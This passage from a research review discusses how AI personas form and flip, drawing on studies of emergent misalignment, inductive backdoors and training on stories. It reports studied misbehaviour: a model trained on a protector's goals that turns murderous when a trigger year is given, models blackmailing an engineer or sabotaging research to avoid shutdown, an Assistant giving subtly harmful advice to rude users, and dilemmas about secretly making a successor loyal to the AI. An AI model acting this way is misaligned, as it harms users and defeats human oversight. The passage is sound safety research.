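The correlation under the evil prompt averaged −0.08 but varied widely between models. It was +0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for OLMo, almost exactly the correlation that fine-tuning produced in OLMo (−0.65). The persona explanation also allows malice to vary between questions, since a model might adopt the malicious character more readily when a question resembles those on which it learned to be malicious.

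They also found that bad advice rewritten as code, with the same content, caused roughly half as much misalignment. The rewriting changed only the layout, not the traits or the plot, so neither trait similarity nor folktale roles would have predicted the difference.

A comparison in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives more support to trait similarity. The researchers trained two small models on answers in the voice of an evil character, and trained separate copies on incorrect advice from the OpenAI study. The evil answers made the models much more misaligned, with almost no loss of general knowledge. The incorrect advice lowered their scores on a test of general knowledge but caused almost no misalignment. The first result is unsurprising, since those models were trained to sound evil. The second is more informative because it suggests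 that training on errors alone does not always produce a bad character, at least in small models.

### The two Terminators

In all these experiments, the training data contained something bad. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), by Betley and colleagues, describes a flip that occurred without such data. The flip came from a different experiment than the one in which training on archaic bird names made a model drift into answering as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

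Betley and colleagues based an experiment on the *Terminator* films. In the first, released and set in 1984, a machine travels back in time to kill Sarah Connor. In the second, a machine of the same type protects her son. The researchers trained a model on benevolent goals that match the protector's. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the killer's goals, the opposite of those in its training.

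This looks like a moral reversal, since the machines in both films are strong, capable and relentless and differ mainly in their goals. It is also the closest case so far to a flip governed by a story. The training data contained only the good character, so the bad one and the link to 1984 must have come from the model's knowledge of the films.

The simple explanations would have forecast something different:

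| Basis for the forecast | Told that it is 1995, when the second film is set | Told that it is 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Trait similarity | Protective | Protective |
| Post-training | Ordinary Assistant, or protective | Ordinary Assistant, or protective |
| General plot structure | Protective | No forecast from the date |
| Knowledge of these films | Protective | Murderous |

Trait similarity alone can't explain these results. The model would also need knowledge of the films to work out which character it is playing and recall what that character does in the given year.

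Propp's scheme allows a character to be a villain in one move of a tale and a helper in the next, and the two films fit that pattern well. But nothing in the scheme links 1984 to the villain. A forecast based on plot would also run in the wrong direction, because Propp's functions lead from earlier events to later ones and the films lead from the killer to the protector, while the model went from the protector back to the killer. The model behaved more as if it had switched to a different story in the series than as if it had predicted what happens next.

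Strictly speaking, no character changes sides between the films either, because the protector is a different machine. But the two machines share a body, an actor and the name in the title, which could easily be enough for a model to connect them.

An unfamiliar series would be a better test of general plot structure. A researcher could invent a sequel in which a villain has become a protector, train a model on the protector's goals, and then give it the date of an earlier story it has never seen. If the model became a killer, it would have inferred the villain from a pattern common to many stories. If it remained a protector, the *Terminator* result probably came from knowing two famous films.

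### Playing a villain on request

Although some of these models turn nasty easily, *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots are worse at playing villains than at playing good people. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort characters from scenes in existing fiction into four moral levels, then chose 200 characters from each level. They gave models a profile and a scene for each character and told them to perform as an expert actor would.

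A judge model listed every lapse from the character's traits and gave it between 1 and 5 penalty points. The score was

$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where $D$ is the total penalty, $D_m$ is the largest single penalty, and $T$ is the number of times the character speaks.

| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

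The largest drop is between flawed good people and egoists, so the difficulty seems to begin with selfishness, well before outright malice.

One scene shows what goes wrong. Maeve, a manipulative queen, tries to charm her way into the tower of Erawan, a suspicious king. Claude Opus 4.1 turned this into a shouting match with insults and threats. Its Maeve lost 5 points for giving away vital information and 3 for snarling. GLM-4.6, which had the highest average for villains, wrote a battle of wits, and its Maeve lost 4 points for one reckless provocation. If each Maeve spoke ten times, the scores would be

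$$5 - 0.5(8) - 0.1(5) + 0.15(10) = 2.0$$

$$5 - 0.5(4) - 0.1(4) + 0.15(10) = 4.1$$

Yi and colleagues also found open aggression in place of cunning in other outputs. This is a problem for forecasts based on folktales, in which the villain who seems friendly has to keep up a deception. An Assistant that plays villains this badly would have trouble playing the robber bridegroom, who has to hide his aggression throughout the courtship.

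#### Is post-training responsible?

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, and their analysis of traits gives this some support. Among villains, the worst-played traits included hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness, which developers train models to avoid. But models also played loyal characters poorly, and developers don't train models to avoid loyalty. Moral paragons described as loyal had an average penalty of 3.43, slightly more than the 3.39 for villains described as manipulative. Perhaps models are bad at portraying any trait that depends on a relationship with a particular person.

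Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*. They tested five models on 211 characters and found the same gap between moral and immoral characters. They then compared OLMo before and after the stage of post-training that teaches a model which responses people prefer. This stage raised the average score for both groups but widened the gap from 4.5 to 7.6 points on a 100-point scale. Immoral characters' scores for fidelity to their profiles fell from 13.4 to 7.0.

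The gap existed before preference training, so that training cannot be its only cause. Immoral characters may also be harder to write because their scenes involve more conflict and manipulation.

Jun and colleagues also found that models portrayed personality traits such as extraversion about equally well in moral and immoral characters, but did much worse with immoral characters' goals and principles. Post-training seems to interfere most with portraying what a villain wants. Propp's functions leave out motives, so no one could have predicted this result from them.

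Post-training predicts the results best overall. Trait similarity correctly predicts that characters unlike the Assistant will be harder to play, but it doesn't explain why a change in preference training widens the gap. Folktale roles give no reason to expect villains to be especially hard to play, since storytellers need them at least as much as heroes.

The models in both studies are no longer current, and newer ones may play roles better, but the problem has not disappeared. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) cast three models as an antagonist in a game. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to break character, while the two open models did not ease off when the player signaled them to.

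### Acting a villain and becoming one

A model that plays villains badly can still become villainous after training on a few thousand bad examples, because the experiments set very different standards. To do well in a role-play test, a model has to reproduce a particular villain's character, such as Maeve's charm and aims, but it counts as misaligned if it says something harmful, even as a crude, shouting villain.

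There is also evidence that role-play and emergent misalignment differ inside the model. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares models trained to play historical figures, such as Darwin and Thucydides, with emergently misaligned ones. It tracks the direction in a model's activations that separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. Training in a historical role barely moved this direction, leaving a cosine similarity of about 0.97 to the original. In the misaligned models, the similarity fell to about 0.58. The paper interprets this to mean that role-play selects a persona, while emergent misalignment also changes part of the model's picture of the world.

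Darwin is not a villain, though, so the two cases differ in whether the model is acting as the character or becoming it, and also in whether the character is harmful. Training a model to play Iago would separate these differences. The boundary between acting and becoming also isn't sharp, since one form of character training made a larger model treat some modern truths as less true.

Playing a role can also affect what a model does next. In tests by Lu and colleagues, playing a demon led to more harmful answers. The role was still in the conversation when the model gave those answers, and the model's parameters had not changed. A model trained on insecure code has changed parameters and can give harmful answers without such a role.

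Costa and Vicente's results suggest that fine-tuning on insecure code would make a model worse at playing villains, since a model that gives cruder and less stable answers in character would probably lose Maeve's subtlety altogether. If playing villains and giving harmful answers were the same ability, the fine-tuning should make the model a better villain. Researchers could check by running the villain test on one model before and after the fine-tuning. If harmful answers rose while acting scores fell, that would be strong evidence that the two abilities are separate.

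## Stories in pretraining data and the features they activate

If fine-tuning brings out a villain persona that a model already had in some form, the model probably learned about villains in pretraining. This supports the folktale hypothesis only if much of that learning came from stories.

### How much of the text is fiction

Dolma 3 is one of the few recent corpora whose contents outsiders can inspect. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built it for its Olmo 3 models, including the one in which Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced persona features. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the sources of the 5.9 trillion tokens used in the main stage of pretraining:

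| Source | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% |
| Program code | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 2.6% |
| Scientific papers in LaTeX | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% |

The mix has no separate entry for books, so nearly all of its novels and folktales must come from web pages. Ai2 sorted these pages into 24 topics but didn't sort them by format, so its figures don't show what share is fiction.

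The nearest estimate comes from *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the 24 topics along with 24 formats and applied both to 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text. The format "Creative Writing", which covers short stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics, made up 1.9%. The topic "Literature" made up 4.9%, but it mostly covers literary criticism, linguistics and philosophy. Stories go under whatever they are about, so a book excerpt about a first date, an example from the instructions, belongs in "Social Life".

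These shares change a great deal when developers select the text they think is best for training. Wettig and colleagues compared several ways of doing so:

| Text selected | Creative Writing | Literature |
|---|---|---|
| All the cleaned web text | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| Pages with high educational value | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| Pages resembling a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations | 5.4% | 7.7% |
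| Mix predicted to do best on two question-answering tests | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The same web text could therefore give one model 18 times as much creative writing as another. The figures are also approximate because the labels came from a small classifier trained on a large model's output. On pages where the large model was confident, the classifier agreed with it about the format 91.8% of the time overall and 80.5% of the time for the hardest format.

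Books were more prominent in older corpora. Roland and So (2026) observe in *Generative AI & Fictionality* that the most popular training sets since the first GPT have included substantial collections of novels. They add that engineers commonly believe fiction is rich enough to cover every kind of social situation, but have rarely examined this belief. BookCorpus, an early collection, consisted of free fiction by amateur writers, most of it romance, according to *Fiction Sentence Expansion and Enhancement via Focused Objective and Novelty Curve Sampling* (2019). The original *Dolma* (2024) included public-domain books from Project Gutenberg, but these made up only about 0.3% of the tokens used to train one of Ai2's models that year.

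Outsiders know much less about closed models. *OLMo* (2024) notes that developers often keep pretraining data private even when they release a model's parameters, and that their documentation often lacks detail. For most commercial chatbots, nobody outside the company knows how much fiction the model was trained on, which books were included or how often each was repeated. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) argues that ChatGPT can do a passable impression of the novelist Ben Lerner because it undoubtedly trained on his writing. This is plausible, but the impression doesn't show how much of his work was in the training data, and reviews that quote him may have helped.

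### Folktales, modern fiction and writing about both

None of the 24 topics or 24 formats is specific to folktales, fan fiction or plot summaries, so these figures don't show how much of the data each makes up. A rough calculation suggests that folktales are a very small part of it. The Grimms' tales come to perhaps 300,000 words in English, or 400,000 tokens. One copy would make up about one in every 15 million tokens of the Dolma 3 mix. A thousand differently worded versions of the whole collection would still make up less than 0.01%.

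Modern fiction is presumably far more common, but corpora don't include all kinds equally. *FicSim* (2025), a dataset of long fan fiction, uses recent stories from the Archive of Our Own partly because they are relatively unlikely to be in web scrapes. The site has no official API for downloading its stories.

A lot of text is also *about* stories, such as reviews, study guides and fan wikis. In Wettig and colleagues' scheme, a film's plot summary could count as a "Knowledge Article" or a "User Review" rather than "Creative Writing". Yet it may teach a model more about story roles than the film's script, because a summary can call a character the villain in its first line.

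People also tell stories about their own lives. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) rated 13 million short passages from the original Dolma on features such as conflict and how far the text follows someone's perspective. Reddit posts and Gutenberg books scored high on both, and Wikipedia scored low. Creative writing, personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections were among the highest-scoring formats for perspective. Personal blogs made up 22.9% of Wettig and colleagues' corpus, 12 times the share of creative writing, so a model may learn more about false friends from blogs than from fiction.

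However, the passages were only three sentences long, which is enough for a rater to find a quarrel but usually not enough to tell that a helper was false all along. Johnson and colleagues also chose mostly passages that a classifier had labeled as narrative, so they warn that their figures do not show how common stories are in the full corpus.

### Why a small share can matter

Even a small share of a pretraining corpus is a lot of text. The evil feature in Olmo 3 appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. If only 1% of those tokens were creative writing, the model had already processed the equivalent of about a thousand novels.

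The effect of a text also depends on how many times the model trains on it. Ai2 began deduplication with 38.7 billion web documents. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies and long repeated passages left 9.7 billion. If a thousand websites host the same translation of *Bluebeard*, this process keeps roughly one copy, but a thousand retellings in different words could all survive. Those retellings would be a little like the tales Propp studied, in which the characters and details vary but the acts stay the same.

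Ai2 then changed the proportions. According to Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool*, code made up 1.5% of the available tokens (137 billion of 9.31 trillion) but 6.9% of the final mix. Science and software pages also gained a much larger share of the web text. Ai2 chose these weights by training many small models on different mixes and testing them on mathematics, code and question answering. In a similar experiment, *Olmix* (2026) found that a model trained on the best mix needed a third as many steps to match one trained on the natural proportions. Developers therefore have a strong reason to depart from those proportions, regardless of how that affects the stories in the data.

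Within each topic, Ai2 also favoured pages that a quality classifier rated highly. In one *Olmo 3* example, the top 5% of pages appear seven times and the bottom 40% not at all. Without a count by format, it's unclear whether this raised or lowered the share of stories. The classifier's training examples of good text included chatbot conversations and simple explanations, so it might rate an essay on *Bluebeard* above the tale. But a similar filter nearly tripled the share of creative writing in Wettig and colleagues' corpus.

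Modern genres reuse many folktale patterns. A model can learn most of "The Robber Bridegroom" from a thriller about a charming husband with a locked basement. *FicSim* describes similar borrowing between modern genres, with published authors adopting many tropes that fan communities created or popularised. The reuse of folktale patterns makes it more likely that models know the patterns in the catalogues, but it weakens the claim that folktales are the source. If a model learned about false suitors from thrillers, the ATU number is just a convenient label for the shared pattern.

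### Tracing persona features to documents

Vetter and colleagues took a more direct approach to studying emergent misalignment. Using four open models, they started from the features that produce a bad persona and looked for the documents that activate them.

They largely followed Wang and colleagues' method, but compared copies of each model trained on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice with copies trained on good advice in the same subjects. For each feature $i$, they calculated the difference in average activity:

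$$\Delta_i = \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{bad advice}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{good advice}}$$

Subtracting the good-advice average removes changes that come from learning about medicine or law in general. Most of the features that changed had nothing obvious to do with harm. But in all four models, bad advice strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to make a chatbot ignore its rules. It weakened features for refusals, empathy and the Assistant's identity.

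The researchers picked 25 to 39 promising features per model and steered the original model with each, again allowing at most 10% of answers to be incoherent.

| Model | Features that caused misalignment | Strongest feature | Misaligned answers when steered | After training on bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 25.4–35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 16.7–27.5% |
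| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 22.9–27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 20.7–26.7% |

As a check, they steered three of the models, each with 50 features drawn at random from those that had changed most. The highest misalignment rate for a random feature averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen features.

The strongest features describe more than one kind of villain. In Gemma 3, the strongest feature describes a chatbot persona that proposes cruel plans. In Gemma 2, it describes a villain who lectures people about gender roles. Another Gemma 2 feature, about as strong, produced the line "One world, one people, all worshipping me".

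The Gemma 2 feature closest to a folktale function is one of the weaker ones. It is active on disguises, feigned submission and luring people under false pretences, which is very close to Propp's trickery. Training on bad medical advice strengthened it the 13th most of any feature, so the model seems to connect bad advice with trickery. But steering with it made only 7.1% of answers misaligned, the lowest figure among the seven features that worked. Subtracting it from the model trained on bad medical advice did not reduce misalignment, which was 27.5% before and 28.3% after.

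A feature for modern fiction about AI did better on the second test. The feature, from Gemma 3, represents science fiction about AI, space colonies and dystopias. Adding it made only 4.4% of answers misaligned, but subtracting it from the medical model reduced misalignment from 35% to 4.2%, a larger drop than from subtracting any of the other eight features. The comparison is suggestive at best because it uses single features from different models.

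#### What the top documents were

Vetter and colleagues then took one million web pages from a sample of Dolma 3, with equal numbers from each of the 24 topics. For 23 of the features that caused misalignment, they averaged the feature's activity over all the tokens on each page and inspected the 1,000 pages with the highest averages.

Villains were common in the top documents, especially for Gemma 3's strongest feature. Many of the documents were fan-site pages about fictional characters. The top documents also included many blogs and opinion pieces on political or moral subjects, first-person accounts of abuse, and reports by vigilantes who presented the harm they did as self-defence. Features for sarcasm were active on pages with a mocking tone, across many subjects. For some features, no topic supplied more than 10% of the top pages, compared with about 4% each under an even split.

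This fits an explanation based on similar traits better than one based on story roles. An abuse survivor's blog and a fan page about a dark lord both describe someone who dominates other people, but they need not share a plot. Vetter and colleagues don't report folktales as a recurring theme, although they don't mention looking for them.

The method may also miss plots, because averaging over a whole page favours text that keeps to one subject. A fan page about a murderous bridegroom would score high throughout, while the tale itself, in which he is charming until the heroine finds the buckets of blood, would have a lower average even if the feature were extremely active at that moment.

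The ranking also can't show which kinds of page matter most in practice. Adult content and entertainment each made up about 4% of this sample, but they were 1.1% and 8.1% of Wettig and colleagues' corpus. To estimate what a model would be trained on, the researchers would have to weight each page by how common its topic is and how often developers repeat such pages. Dolma 3 is also only a stand-in, because the developers of the four models have not published their training data. Vetter and colleagues think the contents are probably similar, since both consist mostly of web pages.

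### Training on the documents themselves

If models learned their bad personas from these documents, training them further on the same documents might bring those personas out. Vetter and colleagues tested this with one feature from each of three models. They took the 50,000 top-ranked pages, had a language model score them for quality and harmful content, and generated a question that each page could answer. They kept the best 1,000 question-page pairs.

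In one version, GPT-4o mini removed menus, adverts and other clutter but kept the human author's content and tone. In the other, it used the page only as a starting point and wrote a new question and answer. The researchers also repeated both procedures with random pages. For Gemma 3, the results at the higher learning rate, which makes larger changes to the parameters at each step, were:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
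|---|---|---|
| Human-written, top pages | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| Human-written, random pages | 1.67% | 37.08% |
| Synthetic, from top pages | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| Synthetic, from random pages | 3.96% | 8.75% |

Training on the human-written pages did not reliably cause misalignment in any of the three models, and the highest rate was 4.58%. The raw pages, with their clutter left in, were even less effective, and models trained on them often produced text that looked like a web page. The synthetic pairs were much more effective at causing misalignment. They also worked across models. Gemma 2 reached a rate of 10.83% when trained on pairs made from the pages for Gemma 3's feature.

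So text about villains isn't enough to change a model's persona, at least in this kind of training. But the difference between the two kinds of data is less clear than it looks in the table, because incoherent answers couldn't count as misaligned. Among Gemma 3's coherent answers, about 6.7% were misaligned after training on the human-written top pages, compared with 11.5% after the synthetic pairs. At a learning rate ten times lower, the two kinds of data had almost the same small effect (2.50% and 2.08%). The human-written pages may have failed partly because they damaged the model's ability to answer questions before they could change its persona.

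In the synthetic data, the content did affect misalignment. Gemma 3 gave 25 misaligned answers out of 240 after training on pairs from top pages, and 19 out of 480 after training on pairs from random pages. Across the two Gemma models and two learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.32 times as high with the top pages (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 3.51). Vetter and colleagues caution that the answers are not independent, since each set of 240 comes from one trained model answering eight questions 30 times.

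Another problem with this comparison is that the researchers filtered the top pages using scores for harmful content but appear to have used all 1,100 of the random pages they drew. Some of the difference may therefore come from choosing harmful pages rather than pages that activate the feature. Random pages filtered the same way would have been a fairer control.

The persona selection model could explain why the synthetic pairs worked better. A dark story that a user asked for is weak evidence of a malicious Assistant, just as requested insecure code is, but advice that sounds like an abuser's is much stronger evidence. The synthetic answers had to respond directly to a natural question, so they probably contained more such advice. Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that the synthetic pairs attach a persona from pretraining to the Assistant instead of creating a new one. They leave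 open whether the question-and-answer format or the model-written phrasing is responsible, and propose testing this with human-written answers that have the same content.

These results don't show which documents caused the models to learn these features, because a page can activate a feature strongly without having helped to form it. Finding out would require adding or removing such pages during pretraining, which was beyond Vetter and colleagues' computing budget.

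## Changing the stories a model is trained on

Vetter and colleagues couldn't afford to add or remove pages about villains during pretraining and see how the model changed. In 2026, four groups published experiments that changed a model's training text and compared the results. None of them set out to test a theory about folktales, so what their results imply for such a theory depends on what each group changed.

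### Documents about good and bad AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch. Each learned from 500 billion tokens of web text, then from 50 billion more in *midtraining*, a final stage of pretraining with longer and better documents. Only the text about AI differed. The first version used the web text unchanged. For the second, the researchers removed pages that a keyword list flagged as about AI, roughly 9% of the total. The third and fourth used the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI faces a difficult choice. The AI chooses badly in the third version's documents and well in the fourth's.

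The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it dilemmas with two actions to choose from. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers had generated synthetic documents about the main questions but none about the held-out ones. The table gives the share of bad choices, and the last column is for models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

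| Training text | Main questions | Held-out questions | Main questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI pages removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding good examples therefore made a difference of 36 points before post-training and 25 points afterwards. This is strong evidence that text about AI affects how a model predicts an AI will act, but weaker evidence that the model has a new character. The researchers had generated about 2,800 documents for each main question, so the model had more or less been trained on the answers, and the held-out questions pose similar dilemmas. The versions also barely differed on a questionnaire about general personality traits such as extraversion.

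The version trained with added documents about bad AI was the worst before post-training and the second best afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a behaviour more easily once a model has learned it clearly. But when they added these documents only during midtraining or just after it, bad choices rose to between 67% and 74%, and stayed above 40% after post-training. The timing matters, though nobody has a good explanation for why.

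Nardo's argument implies that a model trained on many examples of virtuous AI should be easier to shift into the opposite persona. The researchers also fine-tuned all four versions on bad medical, financial or sports advice, which provides a rough test of this. All four became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. The good examples don't seem to have made the opposite persona easier to bring out, but they didn't protect against it either.

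#### How much of it was narrative

The synthetic documents were written as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, passages of science fiction and film summaries. If all six forms were equally common, a third of the documents would be fiction, or about 0.3% of the training text. The others also contain a little narrative, since all the documents were supposed to describe what the AI did, why, and why it rejected the alternative. But most of them present a choice and its reasons, with nothing like a donor's test or a false hero's exposure.

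Tice and colleagues also trained models on stories alone. One set was public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a steadfast AI companion for Huckleberry Finn. The other had 28,872 stories about a virtuous being with an unfamiliar name. Both did much worse than the main documents. The obvious reason is that the main documents covered the dilemmas in the test. The researchers also point out that many of a story's tokens describe scenery, plot and other characters, and that their models may have been too small to apply a lesson from Huckleberry Finn's adventures to a question about designing a successor AI.

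### Stories about admirable AI

Stories worked better at Anthropic, which had larger models. In 2025, the company reported that its own models and other developers' sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude's behavior to earlier safety training that consisted mostly of chats and left it unprepared for scenarios where it acts on its own. According to the paper, Claude treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction often does.

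This is close to the idea of narrative agency, in which a persona turns bad because the story requires it. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, which supports the idea that the model was falling back on what it had learned about fictional AI. However, the plot stayed the same, so the comparison shows only that the character the model portrays matters.

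The researchers then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of synthetic stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Misbehaviour in the test scenarios fell significantly, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The researchers also wrote about 12,000 stories that narrated a character's thoughts and showed the character's good "mental health", such as setting boundaries and staying calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these stories to their other documents cut blackmail and similar behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

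Kutasov and colleagues' most effective training mix reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Much of that mix discussed the constitution directly, so the reduction can't be credited to the stories alone. They don't know what makes the stories work, and say that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might be enough.

Another of their results is harder to explain with a theory based on roles. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which the *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the Assistant gives thoughtful advice. After only 3 million tokens of this training, misbehaviour in scenarios where the AI itself faces the dilemma fell from 22% to about 1%. In Propp's terms, the Assistant was something like a donor or helper during training and the central character in the test. We would expect the training to carry over this well if it changed the Assistant's values, but not if the Assistant's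 role largely determined its conduct.

A low score on one test is poor evidence that a persona has changed, because this kind of training doesn't always carry over to other situations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the blackmail test brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but in very different situations the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

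### A good character in the margins

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted comments by a good AI into ordinary web pages instead of writing whole documents about one. A model following a constitution wrote first-person reflections, averaging 53 tokens, on the text that preceded them. The researchers added these to about 10% of the documents, after a marker for the Assistant. About half of the annotated text was harmful and half was benign.

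They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters, adding the reflections either throughout pretraining or only at the end. Models trained on the reflections from the start followed the constitution better and made fewer risky choices in unfamiliar dilemmas. They also prioritised truthfulness and justice, while the other models favoured learning and creativity. Adding the reflections only at the end made models resist jailbreaks but didn't improve their choices in the dilemmas. On the dilemmas, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 points in a smaller model to 19 points in the larger one.

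Tice and colleagues found a smaller benefit from starting early. After post-training, and without further instructions, their model chose badly 13% of the time if the good examples had appeared throughout pretraining and 15% if they had appeared only at the very end. The two groups used different models, documents and dilemmas, so it's hard to say which result is more typical.

The reflections bear on how personas form, although they aren't stories. Their benefits shrank when post-training used answers in a different voice. This fits the persona selection model, in which pretraining can supply a good character without making it the Assistant. The reflections also put a decent speaker next to a lot of nasty text. If models learned from such contrasts that a decent speaker will turn nasty, the models trained on the reflections should have behaved worse than those trained without them, but they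 behaved better.

### Stories about ordinary people

In all these experiments the good or bad character was an AI, or at least something other than a human being. Cocola, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Story Imprinting*, asked whether the Assistant also picks up traits from human characters. They made their stories in three steps:

1. A model writes a dialogue between two people, for instance one in which John asks Alex to comment on a draft.
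2. A model adds narration, which produces a story of roughly 500 to 1,000 words.
3. The researchers turn the story into a training example, in which a user asks for a story and the Assistant replies with this one. The request doesn't mention the trait they are trying to transfer.

In the first experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about someone getting advice on an everyday matter, such as planning a trip. In 100 of them (1.7%), the person asking suddenly insults the helper, who stays friendly but begins to give subtly harmful advice. In the others, everyone is polite and the advice is good.

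Another model then played users who wanted advice in twelve new situations. The Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. For a copy trained only on the benign stories, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. In one example, the Assistant gave cautious advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, but after the user was rude, it told them to bypass the breaker. After a switch like this, the Assistant usually kept sabotaging the user for the rest of the conversation, while still identifying as an AI.

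A folklorist might recognise the donor who rewards polite visitors and punishes rude ones. The Assistant wasn't already playing that part, since GPT-4.1 had harmed rude users in only 0.3% of conversations before any training. However, the test counted only harmful advice, so it would have missed an Assistant that simply became less helpful to rude users. The open model Kimi-K2.6 gave rude users harmful advice noticeably often even without the sabotage stories. When the researchers read some of these conversations, they found that the Assistant had apparently taken the insult as a rejection of its safe advice and reversed it. It was probably trying to please the user, although the reversal looked like revenge, which is a reason not to read too much into transcripts.

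The earlier attempt to change a persona by fine-tuning on web documents about villains failed, but it used different training text and looked for a different effect, so its result does not necessarily conflict with these. The web documents covered all sorts of villains, and the researchers were looking for broad misbehaviour. The stories in this experiment repeated one precise pattern in clean text, about helpers who already resembled the Assistant.

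#### Preferences in the narration

The next experiment concerned a trait that the characters never state. In each story, a helper gives good advice about a spreadsheet or supports someone through a difficulty such as losing a job. In one set of stories, the narration implies that helpers like spreadsheets and dislike giving emotional support, and in another set it implies the reverse. For example, when someone mentions a spreadsheet task, one helper reaches for the keyboard immediately, while another pauses mid-keystroke. Two judge models checked the stories, and the researchers removed any whose narration stated the preference outright.

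After training, the researchers asked Kimi-K2.6 to choose between a spreadsheet task and one that involved giving emotional support. They also asked it to choose between logic puzzles and requests for comforting books or films, neither of which appeared in the stories.

| Training stories | Chose spreadsheets | Chose logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral narration | 43% | 36% |
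| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The model had to infer a preference from body language and then express it as a choice, which no character had done. This is good evidence that a model can learn traits as well as phrases from fictional characters.

### Which characters the Assistant copies

To test whether some characters have more influence than others, the researchers put two kinds of helper in one set of 8,000 stories, one helpful and polite and the other dismissive. When someone told them not to do something, the polite helper began talking about bees and the dismissive one about crows. The researchers then had a simulated user tell the Assistant not to do something. They repeated the experiment with the animals swapped in case one was easier to learn.

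The Assistant picked up the polite helper's animal in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive helper's in about 10%. Cocola and colleagues call this the *affinity effect*, meaning that the Assistant is more likely to take up habits from characters it resembles. It also copied a polite helper more often than a sarcastic helper, a saboteur, a peer who both asked and answered questions, or a polite person seeking help. The gap was smallest for the help-seeker, at about 30% versus 20%.

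When the researchers instructed the Assistant to be dismissive, it switched to the dismissive character's animal. The model had therefore learned both habits and associated each with a kind of person. This suggests how a flip could bring unexpected behaviour even without a plot. A user who pushes the Assistant towards a nastier persona might also get whatever habits the model associates with nasty people.

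The affinity effect also counts against a simple theory of plot, in which the model learns only that certain events follow others. Both animals followed the same trigger equally often, so under that theory the model should have mentioned them equally often. Instead, how often it mentioned each animal depended on the kind of character speaking.

Of the rivals, the saboteur is most like a disguised villain, because he seems helpful while giving subtly harmful advice. The Assistant's preference for the sincere helper over the saboteur does not show that story roles matter, because the two also gave different advice and the model could have told them apart by their behaviour alone. The comparison with the help-seeker involves a conversational role rather than a story role, since someone who asks for advice can be the hero, the villain or neither.

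#### The Assistant's university

The researchers then used the affinity effect to find out what else the model associates with the Assistant. They wrote 7,216 stories with a blank for the name of a university, for example on a mug or a diploma. They filled the blank with an elite university for helpers who had one habit and with a less prestigious one for helpers who had another. Nothing else distinguished the two groups. GPT-4.1 took up the habit paired with elite universities in 49.6% of conversations and the habit paired with less prestigious ones in 21.7%.

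Moral views transferred too. When characters from elite universities argued for putting future generations first and other characters argued for helping people alive today, GPT-4.1 gave future-focused answers to 54.8% of open questions. That share fell to 27.5% when the researchers assigned the universities at random and 21.1% when they reversed them. A second test, in which the model chose between charities, was less clear because the stories had a large effect whoever was speaking. Training with random universities raised future-focused choices from 16.3% to 69.2%.

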